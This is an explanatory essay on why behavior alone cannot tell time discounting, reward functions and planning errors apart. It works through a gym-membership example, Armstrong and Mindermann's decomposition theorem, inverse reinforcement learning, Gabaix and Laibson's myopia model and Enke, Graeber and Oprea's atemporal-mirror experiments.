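# Why behavior alone cannot separate discounting, rewards and planning errors

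## What is being inferred when we infer how much someone values the future?

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use the idea to describe choices whose costs and benefits come at different times, such as saving for retirement, studying for an exam or giving up smoking. Researchers cannot observe these weights directly, so they try to infer from people's behavior how good or bad each outcome was for the person and how much its delay reduced its weight.

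A single act usually fits several explanations. A woman who never exercises, although exercise would make her healthier next year, may care little about next year. She may care a great deal but plan badly, so that every week she expects to start on Monday. Or she may care and plan well, but find exercise more unpleasant than her friends suppose. Anyone who wants to advise her, or to predict what she would do if the gym were free, needs to know which explanation is right.

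### The parts of the model

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function R, which economists call the utility function, assigns each action in each state a number R(s, a) that measures how good the action is for the agent when it occurs. The unpleasantness of a workout lowers the reward during the workout, and the better health raises the reward later, when she enjoys it.

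Delay enters separately, through a discount function d(t), which is the weight on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. An agent facing the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the whole stream at

d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

A policy, written π, specifies what the agent does in every situation, or the probability of each action. This includes situations that never arise. If someone never joins a gym, her policy still covers what she would do with a membership. "Behavior" here means the full policy.

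*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, both good and bad. For example, one planner returns the best policy available, while another takes only the immediate reward into account. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are called a decomposition of that policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy has more than one.

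### Three shapes of discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, at every step, so d(t) = γ^t. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions one way to motivate this, which is to imagine an agent who dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay t by d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls fast at first and more slowly later, which many behavioral scientists think fits people better than exponential discounting does.

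Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler stand-in, with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits it to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). The long-run discount factor δ works the same way as γ. The present-bias factor β applies once to everything in the future. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

| Steps away | Exponential (γ = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.625, δ = 0.8) |
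|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.067 |

With these parameters, all three functions put a weight of one half on the next step, so no choice between "now" and "next" could distinguish them. Their later weights differ. The exponential weight halves at every step. The hyperbolic weight shrinks by a half, then a third, then a quarter. The quasi-hyperbolic weight shrinks by a half once, then by a fifth at every later step.

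### A gym membership and three kinds of agent

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym example to illustrate an odd consequence of the changing ratios. An agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. After buying the membership, the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

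At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The agent has learned nothing new, and the rewards haven't changed. The preference reverses because the benefit's weight relative to the effort falls from two-thirds (1/3 against 1/2) to one-half. Relative to an effort of 16, the benefit of 30 therefore counts as 20 at the start but only 15 at the gym door.

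So what does a hyperbolic discounter do? The discount function alone does not settle it, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and does not foresee its own change of preference. It buys the membership, then goes home, and is out of pocket by 1.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home from the gym. The membership would therefore be wasted, so it never buys one.
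- A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.

All three have the same reward function and the same discount function. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), make the same point about the naive and the sophisticated: their preferences are identical, and they differ only in what they believe about their future selves. (The two economists suspect that most people have a bit of both.)

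A naive agent can lose far more than a membership fee. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts this step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. It can collect a prize at any time, and the prize grows a little with each step it waits. At every step the agent prefers to wait once more and intends to collect the prize next time, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

The distinctions go back to the economist Robert Strotz, who in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) called people who fail to notice the inconsistency "spendthrifts" and described two remedies for those who do notice it. One is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out, as the sophisticated agent does. The other is precommitment, or removing the later option. For example, Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly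 payments, although he could have used the interest he gave up. A resolute person follows the same path as a precommitted one while still having the later option.

### Why only exponential discounting avoids reversals

Strotz also worked out which discounters never have this problem. A plan survives the passage of time only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. In his example, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. In discrete steps the argument is short. Two dates that are t and t + 1 steps away today have the weights d(t) and d(t + 1). Tomorrow they will be one step closer, with the weights d(t − 1) and d(t). If the ratio is not to change, then

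d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t − 1)

for every t. Each weight is then a fixed multiple of the one before, and since d(0) = 1, that means d(t) = γ^t. Any other function of delay allows a reversal in some environment.

In the gym example, an exponential discounter values exercising at −16 + 30γ when it is at the gym and at γ(−16 + 30γ) from the start, so the sign is the same at both moments. With these rewards, the agent would use a membership if γ is above about 0.53 but would buy one only if γ is above about 0.59, so no value of γ makes it buy a membership and then go home without exercising.

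This result applies only when discounting depends on delay alone. Weight can also depend on the calendar date, as in Strotz's example of looking forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. The extra weight he gives that date does not change as it approaches. Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to discount functions that change as the agent ages, and some of these are consistent without being exponential. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final date, and none after it, never revises a plan. A consistent agent can also be very impatient. An agent with γ = 0.1 hardly cares about the day after tomorrow, but its plans stay consistent.

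### What unlimited data could settle

People do not choose the same way every time, so most models use a softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, in which the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Here Q(s, a) is the discounted value of taking a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and σ sets the amount of noise. If exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, an agent with σ = 1 exercises about 27 percent of the time, and this probability falls toward zero as σ shrinks.

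Suppose an observer has watched for so long that they know every one of these probabilities exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately make this assumption. Their observer can already predict the person perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. A quantity is identified if such data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified if they narrow it to a set. Collecting more of the same data does not help when a quantity is not identified, as it would if the problem were a small sample.

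The gym gives small examples of each. Suppose the observer knows all the rewards and knows that the agent is an exponential discounter who makes no errors. If the agent buys the membership and exercises, the observer can infer only that γ is above 0.59. If the agent instead chooses by the softmax rule with σ = 1, the noise in its choices makes the odds of exercising depend on −16 + 30γ, so an observer who knows the exact odds can calculate the exact γ.

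But the observer has to know how unpleasant exercise is. Suppose the observer doesn't, and that its unpleasantness is c. The odds now depend on −c + 30γ, which is −1 both for an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and c = 16 and for a patient one with γ = 0.9 and c = 28. The decision to buy doesn't separate them either, because both would do best to go home from the gym and a membership is worth −1 to both. Their policies match everywhere, so the observer can't tell whether the woman cares little about next year or hates exercise.

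A change in one reward can offset a change in another reward or in the discount factor, so that behavior stays the same. Potential shaping, for instance, moves value between time steps without changing the policy for a given discount function.

### Two fields with one problem

Two research communities work on this inference, and for a long time they worked separately. Dynamic discrete choice developed in econometrics in the 1980s, and one of its classic applications is the decision of when to replace a bus's engine. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) arose in machine learning more than a decade later, as a way to obtain a reward function for a robot or a program by watching an expert instead of writing the function by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use the same Markov decision process and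 the same softmax formula.

Economists mostly infer preferences to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that economists could not tell from past data what a lower tax would do. A team therefore estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. Machine learning researchers mostly infer preferences to build systems that act well. A team working on Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend better routes. Both teams needed to go beyond what people had already done, so a record of past behavior would not have been enough.

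The fields also explain noise in choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the best action, but some of what makes it best is visible only to the agent. In the most common form of IRL, the agent randomizes, as if it valued variety in its own actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that under standard assumptions about the hidden factors, these are the same model, with the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of data. No number of observed choices could therefore distinguish these two accounts of how the agent decides.

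Both fields have tended to assume how people discount the future rather than try to infer it. Rawat and Rust count the discount factor among the unknowns, alongside rewards and beliefs, but note that researchers often treat it as known. Skalse and Abate say that most work in IRL assumes exponential discounting.

### Where the weights belong

Suppose an observer overcame all these difficulties and knew for certain that a hyperbolic function with k = 1 described how the woman at the gym door discounts the future. Is she making a mistake when she goes home?

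Researchers classify the weights differently. O'Donoghue and Rabin write of present-biased *preferences*. Armstrong and Mindermann list time-inconsistency among the biases, which puts it in the planner. Skalse and Abate use the word "preferences" for R alone and make the discount function part of the model that turns R into behavior. The choice doesn't change any prediction, but it does change the advice. If the weights are part of what she values, then exercising is worth −1 to her at that moment and she is right to leave. If they are a flaw in how she acts on her values, and her values count all times equally, then leaving loses her 30 − 16 = 14.

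Strotz recognized this difficulty in 1955. The economist Arthur Pigou had treated impatience as an error of perception, comparing it to a defect in the telescope through which people view their future. Strotz supposed that most people are born discounting the future unevenly and that upbringing teaches them to behave as if they discounted it at a constant rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes but teaches others only a way of planning, so that their old tastes remain and occasionally lead to a binge. Between binges, the two kinds of people can look the same. Even a perfect estimate of d(t) therefore leaves open whether those weights belong to the agent's values or to its planner.

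## How can a patient agent who plans badly act exactly like an impatient agent who plans well?

Suppose the woman in the gym example buys the membership and then goes home, and would do the same every time. An observer who knows this policy still has to work out which rewards, discount function and planner produce it. Many combinations fit her behavior, and some would justify opposite advice.

### Five explanations of a wasted membership

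In the original example, buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefit 30 and going home 0. Each of the following people would buy a membership and then go home:

- The naive discounter is the naive agent from before, who has these rewards and really does value a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its size.
- The impatient buyer discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 and makes no planning errors. She likes buying memberships, so buying has a reward of +1 for her instead of −1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home.
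- The patient bad planner has the original rewards and cares about all times equally. But when she plans, she mistakenly shrinks a reward t steps away to 1/(1 + t) of its size, and she doesn't notice that her plans change. Her sums come out exactly like the naive discounter's.
- The indifferent agent has a reward of 0 for everything, and her planner returns "buy, then go home" whatever rewards it receives.
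- The perverse agent has the patient bad planner's rewards with the signs reversed (+1, +16 and −30), and her planner looks for the lowest total instead of the highest. At the start, the plan to exercise has the lowest total, 1 + 8 − 10 = −1, so she buys. At the gym, exercising comes to 16 − 15 = 1 and going home to 0, so she goes home.

Suppose a helper can get her to follow any of the three possible courses. The table shows what each course is worth by her own values, measured from the start.

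| | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home | Go straight home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Impatient buyer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient bad planner | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perverse agent | −13 | 1 | 0 |

If she is the patient bad planner, the helper should get her to exercise, which is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. That is 13 more than going straight home and 14 more than what she does now. If she is the impatient buyer, she already does what is best for her, and pushing her to exercise would leave her 0.5 worse off. The perverse agent also ends up with her best outcome, but only because she aims for the worst one and fails to follow through. Getting her to exercise would leave her 14 worse off, exactly the amount the patient bad planner would gain.

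The right advice for a naive discounter depends on when the helper asks her. Before she pays for the gym, she wants someone to make sure she exercises, but at the gym door she wants to be left alone.

### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every behavior has explanations like these. They start from a Markov decision process without a reward function, so the observer knows which actions are available and what they lead to. Any function that gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1 is a candidate reward function. (Dividing the gym rewards by 30 makes them fit this range and changes no choice.) A policy picks one action in every state, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

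1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. The second half only restates the definition of "can produce".

The first half implies that no behavior can rule out any reward function. The second half implies that behavior can rule out a planner only if no reward function would lead that planner to produce the behavior. Behavior can therefore never rule out an error-free planner with exponential discounting, because a reward of 0 for whatever the woman does and −1 for anything else makes her behavior optimal at every γ. This means that no behavior can disprove the claim that people never make planning errors.

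Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat the discount function as a separate unknown, but the theorem easily extends to it. If the planner takes both a reward function R and a discount function d, an explanation becomes a triple (p, R, d) with p(R, d) = π. The planner that returns π for every input again proves that any R and any d fit any policy π.

A more ordinary planner gives a more interesting result. Take any planner p and any discount function d, and define a second planner p′ that always plans with d, whatever the agent's true discount function d′ is:

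p′(R, d′) = p(R, d) for every R and every d′.

An impatient person with the discount function d(t) = 0.5^t and a perfect planner p behaves exactly like a patient person with the discount function d′(t) = 1 and a flawed planner p′. The patient person cares about all times equally, but p′ halves the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The two people act alike for all rewards and in all environments because they do the same calculation every time. They differ only in whether the weights in that calculation match their own preferences.

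### How badly a helper could do

Armstrong and Mindermann next ask how much a helper could lose by acting on the wrong reward function. They take the answer from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017), which studies a different source of error, a reward signal that may be wrong. One example is a household robot whose signal is high whenever it stands in the shower. If any error in the signal is possible, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes.

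The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the value of the best policy under R minus the value of π under R. For any policy π that the helper could choose, the bound is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the helper does, its behavior is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. In the gym example, suppose the only two candidates are the patient bad planner's rewards and the perverse agent's. Exercising has a regret of 0 under the first and 14 under the second. Going straight home has regrets of 13 and 1, and buying and then going home has regrets of 14 and 0. Each pair adds up to 14, so one of the two regrets is always at least 7. The lowest expected regret the helper can guarantee is 7, by tossing a coin to decide whether to exercise or to buy and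 then go home.

In general, let M be the value of the best policy under R and m the value of the worst. A policy worth G has a regret of M − G under R. Under −R, the same policy is worth −G and the best policy is worth −m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that. Choosing the R for which M − m is greatest gives the bound.

This is a worst-case claim, and it depends on taking the perverse agent seriously. A helper who thinks such an agent is very unlikely could ignore that possibility and do much better on average. But the helper can't get that probability from the woman's behavior. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the helper must add up its probability under every planner, weighted by how plausible each planner was beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this sum is undefined until someone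 supplies the weights, and they compare the gap to the one Hume saw between "is" and "ought". Watching the woman longer doesn't correct the weights. If the helper starts out believing the naive discounter is twice as likely as the patient bad planner, the odds will still be two to one after ten years of wasted memberships.

### Why more environments do not help

Researchers knew long before this theorem that behavior does not uniquely determine the reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the problem into two parts and showed that an experimenter can eliminate one of them.

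Amin and Singh use the term "representational unidentifiability" for ambiguity about the units of reward, which they regard as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and neither does adding the same constant to every reward, at least in the never-ending environments they study. They also include the constant reward function in this category, since it makes every behavior optimal and no experiment can rule it out.

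The units of reward don't affect predictions of one person's choices, but they matter to a helper who has to weigh one explanation against another. Pushing the woman to exercise leaves her 14 better off if she is the patient bad planner and 0.5 worse off if she is the impatient buyer, so it looks worthwhile on average if the chance that she is the patient bad planner is above about 3 percent. Multiplying all of the impatient buyer's rewards by 100 would not change her behavior, but it would raise that threshold to 78 percent.

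The other part of the problem is experimental unidentifiability, which means that one environment may not offer the choices that would tell two reward functions apart, as when a psychologist watches a mouse in only one maze. Amin and Singh propose changing the environment and observing the agent again. Each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, and each new environment adds more. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function completely, apart from its units.

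In the gym example, the two explanations predict the same behavior, but a new environment can separate them. Suppose the woman is offered a membership at a gym that has closed for good, so that a member can only go home. The impatient buyer would still buy it because she likes buying, but the naive discounter would decline because she would pay 1 and get nothing in return.

However, the patient bad planner also declines, and so does the perverse agent. Amin and Singh's result doesn't cover these two because it assumes that the agent always follows an optimal policy and that the discount factor is part of the environment and known to the experimenter. Under those assumptions, only the rewards are unknown.

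Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be making mistakes. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove it. An experimenter could combine all the experiments into one large environment whose first step sends the woman to one of them at random. Her behavior across the experiments is then a single policy in a single environment, so Theorem 1 still applies. The planners p and p′ lead to the same conclusion without any absurd planner, since they match in every environment an experimenter could build.

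### Is the theorem trivial?

The theorem's proof is one line long, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. They also call the regret bound unsurprising, since they assume nothing about the planner. Everitt and colleagues had said much the same about their own version. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper wanted them to put less emphasis on this part. The reviewer argued that the planner plays the same role as the faulty signal in Everitt and colleagues' version, so adapting the result took little work.

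A more serious complaint is that the proof relies on planners that nobody would believe in. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gave an informal version of the argument, and a commenter replied that they had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, although they could have stabbed themselves. That seems enough to reject the reversed reward function, under which people want to be stabbed.

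Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular candidate reward function. But he replied that the space of reward functions is enormous, and that adding examples until only the right one is left amounts to writing that function by hand. The commenter still thought that a moderate number of simple tests might rule out most of the harmful candidates.

I would put the point about the knife differently, but the commenter is right that nobody should worry about the perverse agent, because she is not a realistic possibility. Her explanation predicts the sandwich perfectly well, so the evidence against her has to come from common sense about people.

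A common-sense rule against absurd planners would not exclude any of the other three candidates, because they all respond to rewards and try to get more of them. All three are also plausible. Economists often use naive discounters in their models, and plenty of people enjoy buying things that they never use. The patient bad planner is Pigou's person with the defective telescope, and psychologists have proposed a mechanism that would produce such a planner, in which people foresee distant rewards only noisily.

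Stronger restrictions leave fewer possible explanations, but they can also presuppose the answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines an agent that is still learning how to act, and assumes only that it is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero with practice. An observer of such an agent can in general infer only which action it prefers in each state, not how much worse the other actions are. Even this modest assumption would exclude the patient bad planner at the gym, who falls short by 14 every time and never improves. But it does so by ruling out lasting mistakes, and whether she makes them is the point in dispute.

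The paper gets more information by assuming the softmax rule, under which the odds that an agent chooses a worse action show how much worse it is. But an agent that follows the rule exactly must know the precise value of every action, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't fit the limits of human reasoning.

### What else an observer might know

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the full policy. This makes the result stronger, since a real observer sees only some of what a person does. But a policy contains only behavior, and an observer may also have other evidence.

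Asking her doesn't settle the question by itself, because her answer is also behavior and her policy already includes it. If she says at the gym door that she wishes she were the sort of person who stayed, she may mean it, which would suggest that she is patient but plans badly, or she may just enjoy sounding determined. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. He adds that knowing every human being's policy wouldn't help either, as the same question arises for each of them. He concludes that the observer must assume which statements to believe before using them as evidence, and that a few such assumptions might make a great deal of evidence usable.

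Looking inside her head may not settle the question either. Armstrong's informal version includes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another until the outsider flips the switch back. We know its entire program, but that doesn't tell us which of three descriptions is right. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. Or it may always do what it wants, and the switch changes its tastes.

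People, unlike this machine, have feelings, as a commenter called Veedrac stressed. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony and thinks anyone who denies that he or she has this preference is wrong about the world. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation, and that it feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret each other in the same way. The two did not reach agreement.

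Much of this dispute doesn't affect the question of discounting, though. Suppose Veedrac is right and an observer could measure exactly how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is for the woman. If she found buying the membership unpleasant, the observer could rule out the impatient buyer and the perverse agent, who both enjoy it, and the indifferent agent, who feels nothing. But the naive discounter and the patient bad planner dislike the exercise equally and enjoy its benefits equally, so the observer's measurements would be the same for both.

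### Does she have a reward function at all?

The last assumption is that a person divides into a reward function and a planner at all. The commenter with the knife also doubted this, arguing that if nobody built the person out of these two parts, then no decomposition is the true one, and some are just more useful than others.

There may well be no true decomposition of the woman's behavior into rewards, discounting and planning errors. If so, an observer would no longer be looking for a hidden fact about whether she is patient. But a helper at the gym door still has to decide whether to encourage her, and needs some standard for which outcomes are better for her. The helper could no longer hope to settle this by discovering the true decomposition, and two helpers who find different decompositions useful will still give her different advice.

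### Predicting her and helping her

For many purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct. A gym owner who wants to predict February attendance can use any of the five, because they all give the same forecast. The owner could also just record what people do, without modeling rewards or planning at all. Skalse and Abate similarly note that, in IRL, a program that only has to imitate someone can use a reward function that isn't the person's own, but a program that has to serve the person's preferences can't.

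Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an example from physics. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around, exactly as general relativity predicts, could not be distinguished from Einstein's theory by any experiment. This has no practical importance, because engineers could use either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that set out to satisfy one could produce a very different world from an AI that set out to satisfy the other. A commenter on the post noted that the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. A helper is in that position because it cares about the person's preferences, which are where the two accounts differ.

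Another commenter described a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. A helper concludes that drinking coffee is a mistake, because she would rather not but can't wake up without it. If she tried heroin, she would probably want more of it, so a helper with a different theory of human error could conclude that avoiding heroin is her mistake. Both theories fit everything she has done, so most people must be relying on something other than her behavior when they find the first reasonable and the second appalling.

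Yet it usually seems easy to tell what other people want. Armstrong suggests that people understand each other largely by empathy, which gives them a prediction of what the other person will do and a judgment about that person's goals at the same time. When the prediction comes true, the judgment seems confirmed too, even though only the prediction was tested.

The same problem affects economic policy. Rawat and Rust note that models which only summarize behavior can't be used to assess how a new policy affects people's welfare, which is partly why economists infer preferences. A study of Denmark's car taxes found that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on fuel, would raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off. Like nearly all such work, the study assumes that people choose rationally. But one driver may care little about next year's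 fuel bills, while another cares about them fully but gives them too little weight in the showroom. If both give the bills the same weight when they choose, they buy the same cars under every possible tax, so the forecasts of revenue and emissions are the same for both, but the effects on their welfare differ. A tax that steers them toward a more economical car takes away something the first driver wanted, but it may correct the second driver's mistake.

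## Is real impatience partly a failure to foresee the future clearly?

Pigou thought that most people were like the patient bad planner, who undervalues distant rewards only by mistake. His evidence was that past pleasures also look smaller with distance, which a lack of concern for the future can't explain.

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) turn Pigou's idea into a model that competes with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Laibson helped to make popular. They compare the patient bad planner to a driver who sees a pothole far ahead, takes it for a small one and hits it. Swerving early would have meant a loss of 2 and hitting the pothole means a loss of 4, but from a distance the average driver expects a loss of only 1.3. Hitting the pothole therefore doesn't show that the driver cares less about future damage.

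### How blurred foresight produces hyperbolic weights

The agent in the model gives equal weight to rewards at all times, but doesn't know exactly how good a future reward will be. Imagining it gives her a signal s = u + ε, where u is the reward's true value and ε is a random error that averages zero. More distant rewards are harder to imagine, so the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, and is nt for a reward t steps away. She also knows from experience that rewards of this kind average zero, with variance V.

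She shouldn't take the signal at face value, because a very high or very low signal probably owes some of its size to error. Instead she multiplies it by some weight w. Her estimate ws then misses the truth by (1 − w)u − wε, and the average square of that miss is

(1 − w)²V + w²nt.

This is smallest when

w = V/(V + nt) = 1/(1 + (n/V)t).

If the rewards and errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the same weight. The errors average out over many occasions, so her average estimate of a reward truly worth u is u/(1 + (n/V)t). This has the same form as hyperbolic discounting with k = n/V, although she doesn't discount. Gabaix and Laibson call this "as-if discounting".

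When each step adds noise with variance equal to the prior variance, n/V = 1 and the weights are 1/(1 + t), as in the gym example. On average, a reward worth 12 then looks like 12 when it is immediate, 6 when one step away, 4 at two steps and 3 at three.

The exact hyperbola depends on the noise growing linearly with delay, but Gabaix and Laibson prove that the apparent discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance of the noise grows at a steady or slowing pace. For the agent to look like an exponential discounter, the variance would have to grow exponentially, which they consider a heroic assumption.

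These are averages, and her individual choices vary. Suppose n and V are both 100, and she can have a reward of 10 now or 24 in two steps. On average she estimates the 24 at 8, so she usually takes the 10. But about a third of the time she imagines the later reward vividly enough to wait for it. A true hyperbolic discounter who never erred would take the 10 every time, so an observer might try to tell the two apart by whether their choices vary.

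Noise in an agent's choices can't show that she foresees the future poorly if true discounters can be noisy too. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that the agent discounts future rewards and that her choices are somewhat random. The scientist's model predicts the probability of every choice exactly, and the scientist mistakes the effect of her imperfect foresight for a time preference of 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay. The agent even changes her mind as rewards approach, as a naive discounter does, because she sees them more clearly.

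### Signs of poor foresight

If noise causes the apparent discounting, anything that reduces the noise should make people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect more patience from people who know the subject, have time to think, or face stakes high enough to be worth thinking about. Distraction and alcohol should have the opposite effect.

A good deal of evidence fits the idea that impatience is partly a failure to foresee the future clearly. People with higher IQ scores discount less, and people under cognitive load discount more. In one experiment, subjects who had to spend an hour considering how to divide a task between now and later chose more patiently than subjects who decided at once. When researchers explained to older workers how much their Social Security benefits would rise if they retired later, the share working a year afterwards was four percentage points higher.

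Most of this evidence can be explained another way. Clever people may care more about the future, and an hour's wait may weaken a temptation without improving anyone's forecast. The older workers learned that waiting pays more than they had thought, which would make waiting more attractive to an impatient person too.

Differences between tasks are harder to explain by time preference. Monkeys that chose between abstract rewards on a screen behaved as if they discounted by 10 percent per second, but they showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. A single discount function can't produce both results, so at least one of them must reflect something other than time preference, such as not understanding the task.

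The model's most distinctive prediction concerns kinds of rewards that do not average zero. The agent shrinks her estimate of such a reward toward the average, and shrinks it more the further away the reward is. Suppose the average is 1 and n/V is 0.1. With distance, a reward worth 3 looks worse and a reward worth ½ looks better. An experience worth −1 looks bad up close but good from more than ten steps away. This might lead someone who usually enjoys parties to accept an invitation to a dull one two months ahead and regret it on the day. True discounting can't produce this reversal, because a bad experience multiplied by a positive weight is still bad.

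But this test works only if the observer knows that the party is worth −1 to her. Her choices alone could also be explained by the party having a positive reward when she accepts, perhaps because she likes being someone who says yes, and a negative one on the day.

### Discounting without any delay

Experimenters can get around this problem by setting the value of each option themselves. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) did this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay.

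Five hundred people recruited online each received 18 problems about delayed money. In a typical problem, the subject chose between $50 in 12 months and a series of smaller amounts today. The amount at which she switched showed what the delayed $50 was worth to her.

Each subject also faced 18 "atemporal mirrors" of these problems. Instead of $50 in 12 months, the mirror offered an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 percent each time. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and anyone who valued the offer differently stood to lose money. Subjects had a one-in-five chance of a bonus based on one of their choices. The delayed payments were hypothetical, so Enke and colleagues could ask about delays of up to seven years.

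A subject who valued the mirrors correctly would have looked equally impatient over every interval, discounting by 39 percent for every 12 steps. Real subjects undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. This made them look extremely impatient over short intervals and much less so over long ones, which is the hyperbolic pattern. In the delay problems, their implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, or 86 percent as much. Enke and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirror choices and got β = 0.85, which most economists would read as present bias.

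People tended to give similar answers in both tasks. The correlation was 0.34 after Enke and colleagues removed the differences between problems, which is about as high as when people answer the same delay questions twice, several months apart.

Enke and colleagues also measured what they call cognitive uncertainty. They asked another 645 people, after each choice about delayed money, how sure they were that the choice reflected what the payment was worth to them. These people expressed some doubt about three-quarters of their decisions. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the annual impatience implied by their choices fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions but only by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. When people were confident and also gave the same answer twice, the decline was a tenth as large as in the other decisions.

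Another 302 people saw either the amounts or the dates written as arithmetic, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40, and had 25 seconds to respond. Their choices were more hyperbolic, although the payments and delays were the same kind as before. Cognitive uncertainty also predicted the pattern among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

### What the mirrors can separate

In the mirrors, unlike in the gym example, the experimenters fix what each option is worth, and it is safe to assume that subjects want more money. Any departure from the right answer is therefore a planning error. If people make the same errors with real delays, a researcher can subtract the mirror errors from the delay choices and treat the rest as preference.

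This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the subtraction depends on an assumption about the planner that the delay choices can't confirm. But the assumption is much more believable than most. If it holds, most of the decline in impatience over longer delays is error, and even a person with perfectly exponential preferences could show it.

Errors of the kind the mirrors detect can't explain one part of the usual picture of present bias, the special attraction of money today. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, subjects became about 4 percentage points less impatient, but the corresponding change in the mirrors made them about 4 points more impatient.

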